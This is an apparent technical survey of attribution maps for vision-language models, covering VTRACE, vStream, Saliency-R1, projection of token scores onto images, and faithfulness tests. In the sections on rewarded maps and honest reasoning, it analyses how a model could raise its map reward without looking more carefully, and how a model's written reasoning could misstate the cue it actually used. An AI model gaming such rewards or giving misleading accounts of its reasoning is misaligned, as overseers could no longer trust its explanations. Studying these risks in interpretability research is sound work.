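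The multiplier is the same for every patch, so it leaves a heat map of the image unchanged. It only affects how patches rank against words. VTRACE skips the step if either part, or either sum of raw scores, is zero or negative.

### What VTRACE gained

The main test used Qwen3-VL-8B on six sets of visual reasoning questions and compared VTRACE with seven other methods. The target was the likelihood of the complete response, with its words fixed. For joint rankings of image and text, VTRACE had an average insertion score of about 0.61, against about 0.57 for the best rival, an improvement of 7.1 per cent. Its average deletion score, where lower is better, was about 0.18 against about 0.22, an improvement of 18.0 per cent. For image patches alone, insertion improved by 6.8 per cent and deletion by 9.3 per cent.

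An ablation removed one component at a time.

| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| No subtraction of averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| No indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| No rescaling of image scores | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

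The indirect paths account for most of the advantage. But these paths run through every kind of token, including other patches, the question and the written reasoning, and the ablation does not separate them by type. Some of the gain may therefore come from tracing how the language model mixes visual tokens before it writes anything.

The test also cannot confirm that image evidence affected the final answer through the written reasoning. If the reasoning is held fixed, blurring the frosting does not change the probability of "B", so the scores show only that VTRACE finds patches that influenced some part of the response. Testing whether those patches decided the answer would require letting the assistant write new reasoning for the altered photograph.

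VTRACE is fast enough for long responses. Attributing every generated token took 0.26 seconds, barely longer than the 0.24 seconds for a single span, because both use the same table of links. At around 3,000 tokens, it used 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP. The evaluation covers only questions about images, and *Tracing the Evidence* lists questions about several images and longer tasks as open. VTRACE was not the best method in every test. On visual puzzles with InternVL3.5-8B, for example, attention rollout had a slightly higher insertion score for image patches, 0.622 against 0.617.

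### Attribution while the assistant writes

One can also map each step of the reasoning separately. The map for the step that introduces "cake" would show the slice, and the map for "B" would correctly be nearly blank. Measuring these maps by removing image regions would take one forward pass per region, run on the fixed response after the assistant has finished.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, replace most of that work with a prediction. Their method, vStream, groups the visual tokens into regions, typically between 16 and 128, by clustering features from a separate vision model. The quantity to predict is the fall in a step's log-probability when no position can attend to a region. For step $S$ and region $k$, vStream estimates it as

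$$\hat\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{\ell,h} w^{(\ell,h)} \, a_{S,k}^{(\ell,h)},$$

where $a_{S,k}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the average attention from the words of the step to the region in one head. The weights $w$ are the only thing to learn, one for each head. Kang and colleagues fitted them on 2,000 examples, blocking 32 random combinations of regions in each and measuring the true effect. This took about four and a half hours on one GPU. Afterwards, a background process can score each finished step while the assistant writes the next.

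The results below are averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task. The rank correlation compares predicted effects with measured effects, and the fall is how much the log-probability drops after blocking the five highest-ranked regions.

| Method | Rank correlation | Fall, top five regions blocked | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
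| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Average attention and vStream use the same attention weights, so the difference between them comes from learning which heads matter. vStream matched the slower methods with roughly a hundredth of the computation, but it had some advantage because its training target used the same kind of blocking as the test. The correlation column is hard to interpret because random scores should have an average correlation of about 0, not 0.31.

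A set of weights works best on the kind of image it was fitted to. Weights fitted only to maths problems reached a correlation of 0.72 on maths but 0.54 on documents. Fitting the weights to a mixture of image kinds restored full performance.

A more serious concern is that Kang and colleagues fitted the weights only on responses with correct final answers. When the reasoning went wrong, the agreement between predicted and measured effects dropped about 20 per cent of the way through. They suggest using this drop as an early warning, along with how much the maps shift between regions, which is greater in failing responses. The amount of shifting in the first 30 per cent of the reasoning predicted failure with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69. But if the estimates become less accurate in failing responses, some of the shifting may be estimation error. A surprising map from a wrong answer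 is worth checking by blocking the region.

### Maps as a training reward

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use maps to train the assistant. They reward responses whose maps are bright over the part of the picture that matters for the question, to encourage the assistant to base its reasoning on that part.

Their map divides up the logit of a generated word $t$. The direct contribution of visual token $p$ is

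$$c_p = \sum_{\ell,h} \alpha_p^{(\ell,h)} \; w_t \cdot W_O^{(\ell,h)} W_V^{(\ell,h)} h_p^{(\ell-1)},$$

which is the vector that each head passes on from the token, scored against the word's row $w_t$ of the unembedding matrix and added up over heads and layers. Negative totals become zero. Everything in the formula is available after ordinary generation, so the map needs no extra forward or backward pass.

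For a final answer, Gong and colleagues replace the attention weight $\alpha_p$ with the product of two attention tables, one from image to reasoning and one from reasoning to answer. This keeps only the paths that go from image to answer through exactly one reasoning token. In the three-link case, it would give the image 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and leave out the direct path's 0.05. They call the procedure heuristic. It is a simplification because it multiplies the two tables within one layer, although information can move from one token to another only once per layer.

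The training set contains 8,080 questions, each with a box around the relevant part of the image. The reward for a response is one point for a correct answer, plus one for the right format, plus the share of the map's brightness inside the box. Two correct, well-formatted responses with 40 and 20 per cent of the brightness inside the box would receive rewards of 2.4 and 2.2. Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the assistant writes eight responses to each question and learns to favour those with above-average rewards.

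For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average share inside the box rose from 19.26 to 30.08 per cent. A control model trained in the same way without the map reward reached 25.32 per cent, so the reward accounts for less than half of the rise. The rewarded model scored 1.5 points higher than the control on average over nine benchmarks. More than half of that gain came from SalBench, a test of spotting the odd one out, where it scored 63.7 against the control's 56.5. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, it scored 88.1 against 87.3.

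A model rewarded only for its maps, not for correct answers, averaged 0.6 points below the full version. Rewarding maps that were closer to the boxes evidently did not harm the answers much.

### Is a rewarded map still good evidence?

In an ordinary assistant, a map that is bright inside the box is some evidence that the assistant used that region, because nobody trained the map to look that way. Once training rewards that brightness, the reward becomes another possible explanation for it. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated a model's attention without affecting its predictions. Gong and colleagues' map could also change without the answer changing, because it omits the feed-forward blocks. For example, if the attention heads added 0.5 to a word's logit from patches inside the box and a feed-forward block subtracted 0.5, the map would become brighter but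 the answer would stay the same.

GRPO makes this kind of cheating less likely than training directly on the map would. All eight responses to a question come from the same weights, so their rewards differ only because their words differ. Training should therefore favor responses that mention the object in the box and little else, and Gong and colleagues report that the reasoning became more concise after training. The shorter reasoning may be a real improvement, but it could also raise the share inside the box without making the assistant look more carefully.

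A test of whether the map reward makes a model rely more on the relevant region should use something the reward did not measure. Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on their maps and got results comparable to or better than those of older methods, but they used Qwen2.5-VL-3B without the map reward. They tested the trained model by adding noise to the image. Mild noise on the relevant region lowered the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 points and the original model's by 10.0, which suggests that the trained model did rely on the region more. They also state that background noise hurt the trained model less than the original, but in their published figures the trained model lost at least as much accuracy as the original in every noise condition.

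Gong and colleagues call agreement between map and box "faithfulness", but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is plausibility. The agreement also stops being an independent measure of success if the model was trained on it.

*Tracing the Evidence* describes a use of maps in training that carries less of this risk. The method rewards answers as usual and uses VTRACE only to choose the 40 per cent of response tokens that count 1.5 times as much in the update. Because the reward does not depend on the map, training puts less pressure on the model to produce a particular one. The method raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.99 to 65.27.

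### Whether the reasoning is an honest account

Written reasoning can be wrong about what the assistant relied on in the image, even when the map is faithful. Suppose a small card behind the plate reads "carrot cake". The assistant gets "cake" from the card, but writes that the layers and frosting show the dessert to be cake. Every statement in its reasoning is true, and "cake" does lead to the answer "B", but the implied explanation for why the assistant wrote "cake" is wrong. A faithful map of that word would highlight the card.

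Such omissions may be common. *Tracing the Evidence* cites a 2025 study by Balasubramanian and colleagues in which models were less likely to acknowledge subtle visual cues that had biased them than explicit cues in the text.

Editing the written reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it. If a researcher changes "cake" to "pie" in the text, leaves the photograph alone and still gets "B", the answer did not depend on that word. If the answer changes to "A", it did, but the assistant's stated reasons for "cake", the card and the frosting, could still be false. The researcher can test each reason by covering that part of the photograph and letting the assistant reason again from the start.

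VTRACE can help choose which regions to cover, but it may miss the ones that matter most here. A comparison on four questions used the measured effect of blurring each patch as the reference. VTRACE did better than the other methods on two questions, tied on one and came second to AttnLRP on one. *Tracing the Evidence* concludes that VTRACE can miss important regions when the reasoning does not clearly reflect them. This could happen with a card that the assistant read but never mentioned, so a search for hidden reasons should also cover regions that the map does not highlight.

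## Drawing token scores back onto the picture

Most methods that score visual tokens produce a list of numbers, such as 576 scores for the word "fork" in an answer. Drawing these scores on the photograph requires reversing what the assistant's image processor did to it. A mistake can put a correct score on the wrong part of the photograph, and the map may still look reasonable.

### One token per patch

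Suppose the cake photograph is 640 pixels wide and 480 high. LLaVA-1.5 pads an image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). If the padding is split equally, this photograph gets an 80-pixel strip above it and another below. Each of the 24 columns of tokens then covers 640 / 24 ≈ 26.7 pixels of the original. The top three and bottom three rows contain only padding, and they hold 144 tokens, a quarter of the total.

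To draw the map, one arranges the scores in 24 rows of 24, enlarges the grid to 640 by 640 pixels, and cuts off the top and bottom 80. For a picture of width $W$ and height $H$, with $S$ the longer of the two, the token in row $r$ and column $c$ (counting from 0) covers a square with sides of $S/24$ pixels. Its top left corner is at

$$x = \frac{cS}{24} - \frac{S-W}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{rS}{24} - \frac{S-H}{2}.$$

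A program that stretches the whole grid, including the padding, onto the 640 by 480 photograph places the scores for the middle correctly but draws those for the top and bottom edges 60 pixels too far in, which is more than two patches. A cake in the centre of the picture would not reveal the error. Rescaling the brightness is also best done after cutting off the padding, because the highest score may be in the padding. If the padding holds a large share of the total score, that is worth reporting.

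Other programs crop instead of padding. Neo and colleagues describe a LLaVA pipeline that first crops the image to a square. A centred crop of the cake photograph keeps the middle 480 pixels, so each patch covers 20 pixels and column 0 starts 80 pixels from the left edge. The assistant never receives the outer strips, so the map should leave them blank. A dark colour would suggest that the assistant received them but did not use them. The safest way to find out whether a program crops or pads is to save the processor's output and look at it.

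### What smooth enlargement hides

LVLM-Interpret enlarges its grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest token scores. A token that scores 1 among neighbours that score 0 becomes a soft spot about 53 pixels wide that fades towards its edges. Repeating each score over its own square instead gives a hard-edged block 27 pixels wide. The block looks worse but represents the scores more accurately, because they contain no information about shapes smaller than a patch. An interpolated map can seem to follow the curve of the plate when the high scores only cover a few neighbouring squares.

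Smoothing can also join separate regions by creating a bridge of medium brightness between two bright tokens that touch only at a corner. Some resizing functions have an option that places the outermost token centres on the picture's edges, which moves the map outward by up to half a patch. It is better to use the original token scores for tests, and a published smooth map should have the block version beside it.

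Even the block version shows only a token's position, and the encoder has already spread some of each patch's content to its neighbours. It is therefore safer to count the ring of neighbouring squares as part of any bright spot. In the cake photograph, one token and its ring cover 80 by 80 pixels. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues describe how to estimate where the content came from by propagating relevance back through the encoder.

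### Merged patches

Many newer assistants merge neighbouring patches, so each score covers a larger square. In *Qwen2-VL*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe a small network that compresses each 2 by 2 block of encoder outputs into one token. With 14-pixel patches, one token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the resized image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 8 × 8 = 64 visual tokens but takes up 66 positions in the sequence, because one marker comes before the tokens and another after. The offset used to find the visual tokens has to skip the first marker.

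The shape of the grid depends on the picture. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) explains that the processors for Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL resize an image to a multiple of the token size, within limits on the number of pixels. If Qwen2.5-VL rounds to the nearest multiple, the cake photograph becomes 644 by 476 pixels, and its grid has 23 columns and 17 rows. Qwen3-VL uses tokens of 32 pixels, so the grid for the same photograph has 20 columns and 15 rows.

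InternVL merges patches by pixel shuffle, which joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one longer vector. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) calls this operation pixel unshuffle. Gemma 3 averages larger blocks of patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 reduces a 64 by 64 grid of patches to 16 by 16 tokens.

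The table compares these designs on a picture of 896 by 896 pixels. The counts for the two Qwen models come from *VTCBench* (2025), and the others follow from the layouts.

| Assistant | Patches per token | Visual tokens | Pixels of the picture per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 576 | 37 by 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2 by 2 | 1,024 | 28 by 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 by 2 | 784 | 32 by 32 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 2 by 2 | 1,280 | 28 by 28 in the tiles, 56 by 56 in the overview |
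| Gemma 3 | 4 by 4 | 256 | 56 by 56 |

LLaVA-1.5 doesn't merge patches, but its map is coarser than Qwen2.5-VL's because it shrinks the picture first. The gap grows with the size of the picture. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, each LLaVA-1.5 token covers a width of about 167 pixels, while a Qwen2.5-VL token still covers about 28 unless the image exceeds the processor's upper limit and has to be shrunk.

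The size of a token limits what a map can resolve. An object one token wide usually lies across a boundary, so up to four tokens contain a part of it together with some background. Only an object about two tokens wide and high (56 pixels each way for Qwen2.5-VL on this picture) is certain to fill a whole token. Two objects must be the same distance apart for a whole token to be certain to fall between them. A glint five pixels wide on the rim of the plate is far below this limit, so the map can mark only the square that contains it. For a finer map, one can compute gradients at the encoder's output, before the merging, or cover smaller areas of pixels.

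### Resamplers

A resampler, such as the Q-Former in BLIP-2, replaces the grid with a fixed number of learned queries. Each query collects information from all the patches through attention, and the results become the visual tokens. The queries have no positions in the picture, so arranging their scores in a square would produce a meaningless image. Models in the same family can use different designs. The original Qwen-VL compressed its tokens with cross-attention, and Qwen2-VL replaced this step with the 2 by 2 merger, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026).

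To get back to the patches, one can combine each query's relevance with the attention it paid to each patch:

$$m_p = \sum_q r_q \, a_{qp},$$

where $r_q$ is the relevance of query $q$ to the answer token and $a_{qp}$ is the query's attention to patch $p$. Here is an example with two queries and four patches.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of query 1 (relevance 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
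| Attention of query 2 (relevance 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Patch score | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The score of patch 1 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The four scores add up to 1, as do the two relevances, because each query's attention adds up to 1.

The map is flat if every query spreads its attention evenly. If each query gives 0.25 to each of four patches, every patch scores 0.25 whatever the relevances are. The map can also be flat when each query is sharply focused. If four equally relevant queries each give 0.7 to a different patch and 0.1 to the others, every patch still scores 0.25. If all the queries share one attention pattern, the map has that pattern for every word, even if it looks sharp.

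The rule also uses attention to measure how much information a query received from a patch, although a large weight can carry little content. In a resampler with several layers, information can also move between queries, so one has to choose which layer's attention to use or combine attention across layers. For InstructBLIP, which Liu and colleagues describe as having an instruction-aware Q-Former, the attention has to come from a run with the same user text, because the text affects what information reaches the queries.

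When the composed map is flat or hardly changes from word to word, gradients are safer. Multiplying the encoder's output by its gradient and summing the products for each patch accounts for the content the queries collected, without a composition rule. Covering pixels is safer still because it does not depend on how the resampler works.

### An overview and several crops

Many assistants split a large picture into crops and encode each one separately, along with a small version of the whole picture. Each pixel then contributes to at least two tokens. The LLaVA project (2024) announced LLaVA-NeXT with input sizes of up to 672 by 672, 336 by 1,344 and 1,344 by 336 pixels, each of which divides into four crops of 336 by 336. With the small version, the picture produces up to five groups of 576 tokens, or 2,880 in total, which is the maximum that *Don't Ask the LLM* gives for its configuration.

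LLaVA-OneVision extends the scheme. For $a \times b$ crops with $T$ tokens each, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, give the total as

$$L = (a \times b + 1)\,T,$$

where the 1 stands for the overview. A view of 384 by 384 pixels has 729 tokens, in a 27 by 27 grid. If $L$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the model shrinks the grids by interpolation until each view has about $\tau/(a \times b + 1)$ tokens. With four crops, $L$ is 3,645. An invented threshold of 2,000 would leave 400 tokens per view, a 20 by 20 grid in which each token covers 19 pixels of the crop and blends several patches. *When Less is Enough* (2025) reports compression ratios of 1.7 to 2 for larger documents. A program therefore has to read the size of the grid from the model's output instead of assuming 27 by 27.

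InternVL 1.5 stretches the picture to fit its tiles. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?*, give the example of an image of 800 by 1,300 pixels, which the model resizes to 896 by 1,344. The resized image divides into six tiles, two across and three down, each 448 pixels square with 256 tokens. The overview, which they call a thumbnail, adds another 256, so the picture has 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. The stretching is uneven, so a tile token covers about 25 by 27 pixels of the original and an overview token covers about 50 by 81.

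*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* notes that in InternVL3, all 256 tokens of one tile come before those of the next, and the overview comes last, so one has to arrange each tile as a 16 by 16 grid before placing the tiles side by side. If the tiles follow reading order, token 700 (counting everything from 0) is token 188 of tile 2, which is at the left of the second row of tiles. The token is in row 11 and column 12 of that tile, or row 27 and column 12 of the full grid. In the original picture, its square starts 300 pixels from the left and 731 from the top.

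### Adding, averaging or keeping the views apart

In this InternVL example, one overview token covers the same area as six tile tokens. Suppose the overview token scores 0.60, one tile token scores 0.30 and the other five score 0. The table shows how the six squares look under different rules.

| Rule | Square with the 0.30 | Each of the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the overview score among the squares, then add | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
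| Repeat the overview score in every square, then add | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.90 |
| Repeat the overview score in every square, then average | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.95 |

The true total is 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, and only dividing the overview score preserves it. The other two rules, adding and averaging, count the overview six times. When two views cover every pixel, the average is half the sum, so both rules produce the same picture once the program rescales the brightness. They differ visibly only if some areas have more views than others, for example because the crops overlap.

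Dividing and adding suits scores that are shares of a total, such as attention weights or propagated relevance. Logit-lens scores are not shares, so a large square does not have more to divide up than a small one, and repeating and averaging makes more sense. Either way, all views need a common brightness scale. *Don't Ask the LLM* normalises its scores separately within each group of 576 tokens, which suits choosing tokens to keep from every group. On a map, separate scales would make the brightest square in an empty corner look as bright as the brightest square on the cake.

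The third option is to draw one map for the overview and one for the crops. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) goes further in its study of attention in LLaVA-OneVision and analyses only the overview tokens. This avoids combining views and gives every picture the same simple layout, but it leaves out evidence the assistant took from the crops, such as small print. For a disputed word, two maps with their totals are the most informative choice because they show whether a bright area comes from the fine detail or the general scene. Removal tests still have to cover both views, since either can largely compensate for the loss of the other.

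### Seams and separator tokens

The encoder processes each crop separately. If a boundary runs through the cake, no information passes between its two halves until they reach the language model, and their scores may differ sharply along a straight line. Liu and colleagues added a downsampled overview to LLaVA-1.5-HD, a high-resolution variant, partly to reduce the artefacts of splitting, encoding and merging an image.

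A straight edge in the map that falls exactly on a crop boundary may be an artifact of the cropping. To check, one can shift the photograph by a few dozen pixels inside a frame of the same size and recompute the map. If the edge stays where it was instead of moving with the photograph, it comes from the cropping. Interpolating across the boundary hides such edges, so it helps to enlarge each crop's part of the map separately before joining them.

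Some layouts also insert tokens that stand for no part of the picture. LLaVA-1.5-HD drops the tokens that contain only padding and adds a special token at the end of every row to indicate the image's shape to the language model. Applied to four LLaVA-NeXT crops, this processing would turn the cake photograph into 36 rows of 48 visual tokens, each row followed by one separator. If a program cuts this sequence into rows of 48 without removing the separators, each row shifts one square further to the right than the row above, so a vertical table leg becomes a diagonal. Removing the separators before arranging the grid prevents this. Their total score should still be reported next to the map, because they can receive attention or relevance like any other token.

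### Several encoders

Cambrian merges the features of its four vision encoders before the language model receives them, so a token's score cannot be mapped back to a single grid. Xing and colleagues say that aligning features with image regions is unreliable in models with several encoders or resolutions.

They avoid the alignment by placing one mask over the original image before any encoder processes it. Every encoder receives the same masked image, and the mask is already in the image's coordinates. However, the mask cannot show which encoder supplied the evidence.

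Optimising such a mask requires gradients from the answer back to the mask, but ordinary cropping code blocks them because the image libraries Pillow and NumPy don't record how each output pixel depends on the input. Xing and colleagues replaced the cropping and resizing steps with equivalent tensor operations, which keep that record, so the mask goes through the same steps as the picture. The backward pass adds up a pixel's effects through the different views, so no separate rule for combining them is needed. For example, if a pixel affects the target score at a rate of 0.03 through the overview and 0.05 through a crop, its gradient is 0.08. Tensor operations may round or smooth slightly differently from Pillow, so it is worth checking that the answer's probability stays almost the same.

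In the resulting maps, LLaVA-OneVision tended to focus on specific regions and Cambrian on broader ones. Xing and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' designs, since LLaVA-OneVision adds detailed crops and Cambrian combines several encoders. A broad map from an assistant with several encoders may therefore reflect its design rather than an error in drawing the map.

### The placement check

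A simple test can catch most position errors. It involves pasting an easily recognised object, such as an apple, into one cell of a plain picture with the same dimensions as the real photograph, then asking the model which fruit the picture shows. The map for "apple" should be brightest on that cell. The apple should be at least two tokens wide, and the picture should not be square, because a square picture hides mistakes with padding, rows and columns.

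On a 640 by 480 canvas for LLaVA-1.5, an apple 53 pixels wide touches the top edge and starts 533 pixels from the left. It falls on columns 20 and 21 of rows 3 and 4 in the token grid, which are tokens 92, 93, 116 and 117, counting from 0. For InternVL3, *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* pastes crops onto a mean-colour canvas whose sides are multiples of 448 pixels. The processor cuts this canvas into tiles without resizing it, so each tile token covers exactly 28 by 28 pixels.

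Testing with one apple in the centre is not enough, because repeating the test in the corners and on both sides of a crop boundary reveals different faults.

| Where the bright spot appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Correct in the centre, too far in at the top and bottom | The program did not undo the padding |
| One square to the side everywhere | The first visual token has the wrong position in the sequence |
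| Further to the right in each lower row | The separators are still in the list |
| Correct within a tile, but in the wrong tile | The program placed the tiles in the wrong order |
| Mirrored across the diagonal | The program swapped rows and columns |

If the spot is in the wrong place, the attribution method could also be at fault. To check the drawing without an attribution method, one can run the encoder and connector on the canvas with and without the apple and plot how much each visual token changes. The largest changes should be at the apple. If they are in the right cell but the attribution map still misses the apple, the drawing is correct and the problem is in the scores. The same plot shows how far the encoder spreads the apple's information into neighbouring tokens. With a resampler, one has to compare the encoder's patch vectors instead, because the queries have no positions.

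## Testing whether a map is faithful

A map that passes the placement check has its scores on the right squares, but the scores can still be wrong. The two main ways to judge them, overlap with annotated objects and removal of image regions, often favour different methods.

### Outlines against removal

Li and colleagues tested TAM against outlines rather than by removing regions, because removing regions changes the generated text and would require more runs of the model than they considered acceptable.

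Fixed-answer scoring addresses the first objection, and removing patches in groups addresses the second. *Tracing the Evidence* removes the patches in at most 20 groups of roughly equal size, so a complete deletion curve takes at most 21 passes, however long the response is.

If the photograph is fully blurred but the input still contains "a slice of cake on a white plate", the assistant has to continue a sentence it would probably not have written, so its probabilities may not reflect its normal behaviour.

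A more basic problem is that overlap is scored without checking which part of the image the assistant used. A segmentation program that finds cakes in photographs would probably score higher than every method in TAM's comparison, even though it has no access to the assistant. If the assistant took the word from the "carrot cake" card behind the plate, a map that highlights the card is faithful but has an overlap of 0 with the slice, while an unfaithful map that highlights the slice could have an overlap close to 1.

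Overlap also penalises small maps. If the cake covers 100 patches and the map marks only 10 of them and nothing else, the overlap is 10 / 100 = 0.10. An accurate map would therefore score poorly if the assistant relied on only those 10 patches. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they compared different sizes of the same assistant. The larger models tended to encode an object in fewer tokens, so more of the bright area lay on the object, but the maps covered less of the object and the overlap fell.

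Overlap is the right test for someone who wants to use an assistant to locate objects. Li and colleagues also infer from better maps that an assistant's vision is better aligned with its text. That inference is justified only if the maps are faithful, and overlap cannot establish that they are.

### A hundred answers

Xing and colleagues looked at how often a sensible-looking map goes with a correct answer. In 100 random samples, they judged whether each answer was correct and whether the map matched human intuition about where to look. They call the analysis subjective.

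The judgements of answer correctness and map plausibility agreed best on questions about the scene as a whole, where the assistants tended to be right and the maps plausible. On spatial and reasoning questions, the assistants often gave wrong answers even though their maps highlighted the right regions. Cambrian did well on counting questions, although its maps often highlighted regions a person would not have chosen. LLaVA-OneVision had the more plausible maps on most kinds of question, but it was not always more accurate. Sometimes the map seemed to explain a mistake. For example, when asked for the colour of a flower, LLaVA-OneVision answered yellow, and its map highlighted the pistil instead of the petals.

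When an assistant answers correctly but the map looks implausible, the assistant may have used a cue that people overlook, it may have guessed from the text, or the map may be wrong. Xing and colleagues removed questions that the assistants could answer largely without the image, which makes guessing less likely. Their method also did well on deletion and insertion on average, but individual maps could still be wrong. Checking a single case would require covering the highlighted region and scoring the answer again.

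A map can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. *Tracing the Evidence* reports that VTRACE's insertion score for image patches was 0.644 for correct answers and 0.636 for incorrect ones. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.333 and 0.398, so the maps of wrong answers were only somewhat worse.

Xing and colleagues also compared their maps with VQA-HAT, which records where people looked. The overlap was 0.010 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.012 for LLaVA-OneVision, and the rank correlations were about −0.20 for both. They conclude that an assistant's focus can differ greatly from a person's and need not match it. This is hard to reconcile with Shen's test of GLIMPSE, where human maps from the same collection predicted the behaviour of Qwen2.5-VL better than any automatic map did. The two tests used different assistants, and an optimised mask may keep only a small region that is enough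 for the answer, while people look at the whole object. The correlations could also be negative simply because low values mark the important areas in these masks, so comparing a mask without inverting it would reverse the sign.

### Rankings that change with the test

Li and colleagues made their main comparison on COCO captions by Qwen2-VL-2B. Gong and colleagues used removal to test several of the same methods on COCO captions by a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They measured the log-likelihood of the response on a scale where a blank image scores 0 and the original scores 100. The table combines both sets of results. Its last two columns show the score after removing or restoring the 30 per cent of pixels that each map ranked highest.

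| Method | Object overlap (higher is better) | Score after removal (lower is better) | Score after restoring (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 27.37 | 73.29 | 45.24 |
| Class activation map | 21.23 | 78.34 | 28.02 |
| AttnLRP | 9.92 | 52.92 | 45.67 |
| Raw attention | 8.20 | 73.50 | 15.95 |
| Attention rollout | 5.74 | 58.48 | 38.43 |

The class activation map ranks second on overlap and last on removal, and attention rollout does the reverse. TAM has the best overlap and nearly the best score after restoring pixels, but removing its top-ranked pixels does much less damage than removing AttnLRP's.

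*Tracing the Evidence* also reports good results for AttnLRP. With Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar questions, it was the second best of eight methods at ranking image patches, scoring 0.563 for insertion and 0.384 for deletion. These results do not necessarily conflict with its low overlap of 9.92 in TAM's table, because the two comparisons share only AttnLRP and attention rollout, and AttnLRP did better in both. The MMStar test did not include TAM or the class activation map.

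The tests also cover different kinds of text. The overlap test concerns single object words in short captions, whereas the MMStar test concerns complete responses with written reasoning. TAM makes one map per token, so its result on a whole caption also depends on the method used to combine the maps. The overlap test ignores differences in brightness above the threshold, while the removal tests use the full ranking.

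Comparisons within one paper keep most of these conditions the same, but the ranking of methods still changes with the measure. Chen and colleagues compared maps of single words in captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TAM, which its developers tested on outlines, beat the optimised mask on insertion (0.577 against 0.482) and on deletion (0.317 against 0.348, where lower is better), even though the mask was built around removal. The mask did better at pointing, with its highest point inside the annotated box in 67.3 per cent of cases, compared with 53.7 per cent for TAM. The results followed the same pattern with the 3B model.

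Insertion and deletion scores can also rank methods differently. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, attention rollout ranked second of the eight methods in *Tracing the Evidence* on insertion but sixth on deletion. Apparently, the patches it found were enough to recover much of the response, but deleting them left other evidence in the image.

### Order and amount

Deletion and insertion use only the order in which a map ranks the regions. A map that gives the cake 0.9 and the plate 0.1 scores the same as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, even though a reader would draw different conclusions from the two maps.

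Magnitude aligned scoring (MAS), which *Tracing the Evidence* reports in its appendix, also checks the amounts. Let $r_k$ be the rescaled target score after restoring the first $k$ groups of patches, and let $m_k$ be those groups' share of the map's total score. The insertion version is the area under

$$r_k - |r_k - m_k|.$$

Suppose restoring the top quarter of the patches brings the target score to 0.6. A map that gives this quarter 60 per cent of its total contributes 0.6 at this point. A map that ranks the patches in the same order but gives the quarter either 30 or 90 per cent contributes only 0.3.

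On the MMStar test, AttnLRP fell from second place on ordinary insertion to fourth on the MAS version, behind VTRACE, FlashTrace and attention rollout. Ordinary scores are enough for choosing regions to crop or cover. MAS is the better test if readers will take the colours as amounts. It should use the values as drawn, because brightening the faint areas changes the amounts without changing their order.

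### Methods that optimise their own test

Mask optimisation and EAGLE search for regions that do well on the same scores their developers use to judge the methods. Their lead comes partly from better maps and partly from luck.

Suppose no region of the picture matters to a word, but covering any region still shifts the word's score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 64 such shifts would average about 0.05. A search would select the region with that shift, and a test that covers the same regions with the same filling would reproduce it, so the shift would be mistaken for evidence that the region matters.

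Testing a map with different image edits from those used to find it rules out most accidental effects. If the search used blur and superpixels, the test can use noise or a plain colour on square blocks. A region that holds real evidence should still affect the answer, while an accidental reaction to one particular blurred edge should disappear. The test can also have the assistant write a new answer with the region covered, or remove the visual tokens instead of the pixels.

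EAGLE's objective contains no outlines, so it does not explain the method's lead on the pointing test. But pointing measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so it cannot replace an independent removal test.

### Pictures unlike any in training

In a removal test, a change in the target score is taken as the effect of losing evidence, but it may also occur because the altered picture is unlike anything in the assistant's training data. This effect can be strong. In Gong and colleagues' insertion tests on OpenPSG, another collection of annotated photographs, restoring the top 5 per cent of pixels to a blank canvas made the response less likely than the blank canvas alone. The scores for all seven methods were below zero, from −2.71 to −11.77.

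AttnLRP had the lowest of these scores at 5 per cent, but its score of 39.66 at 30 per cent was the best of the seven. The 5 per cent score reflects how the assistant reacts to specks on a blank background more than it reflects the map's faithfulness.

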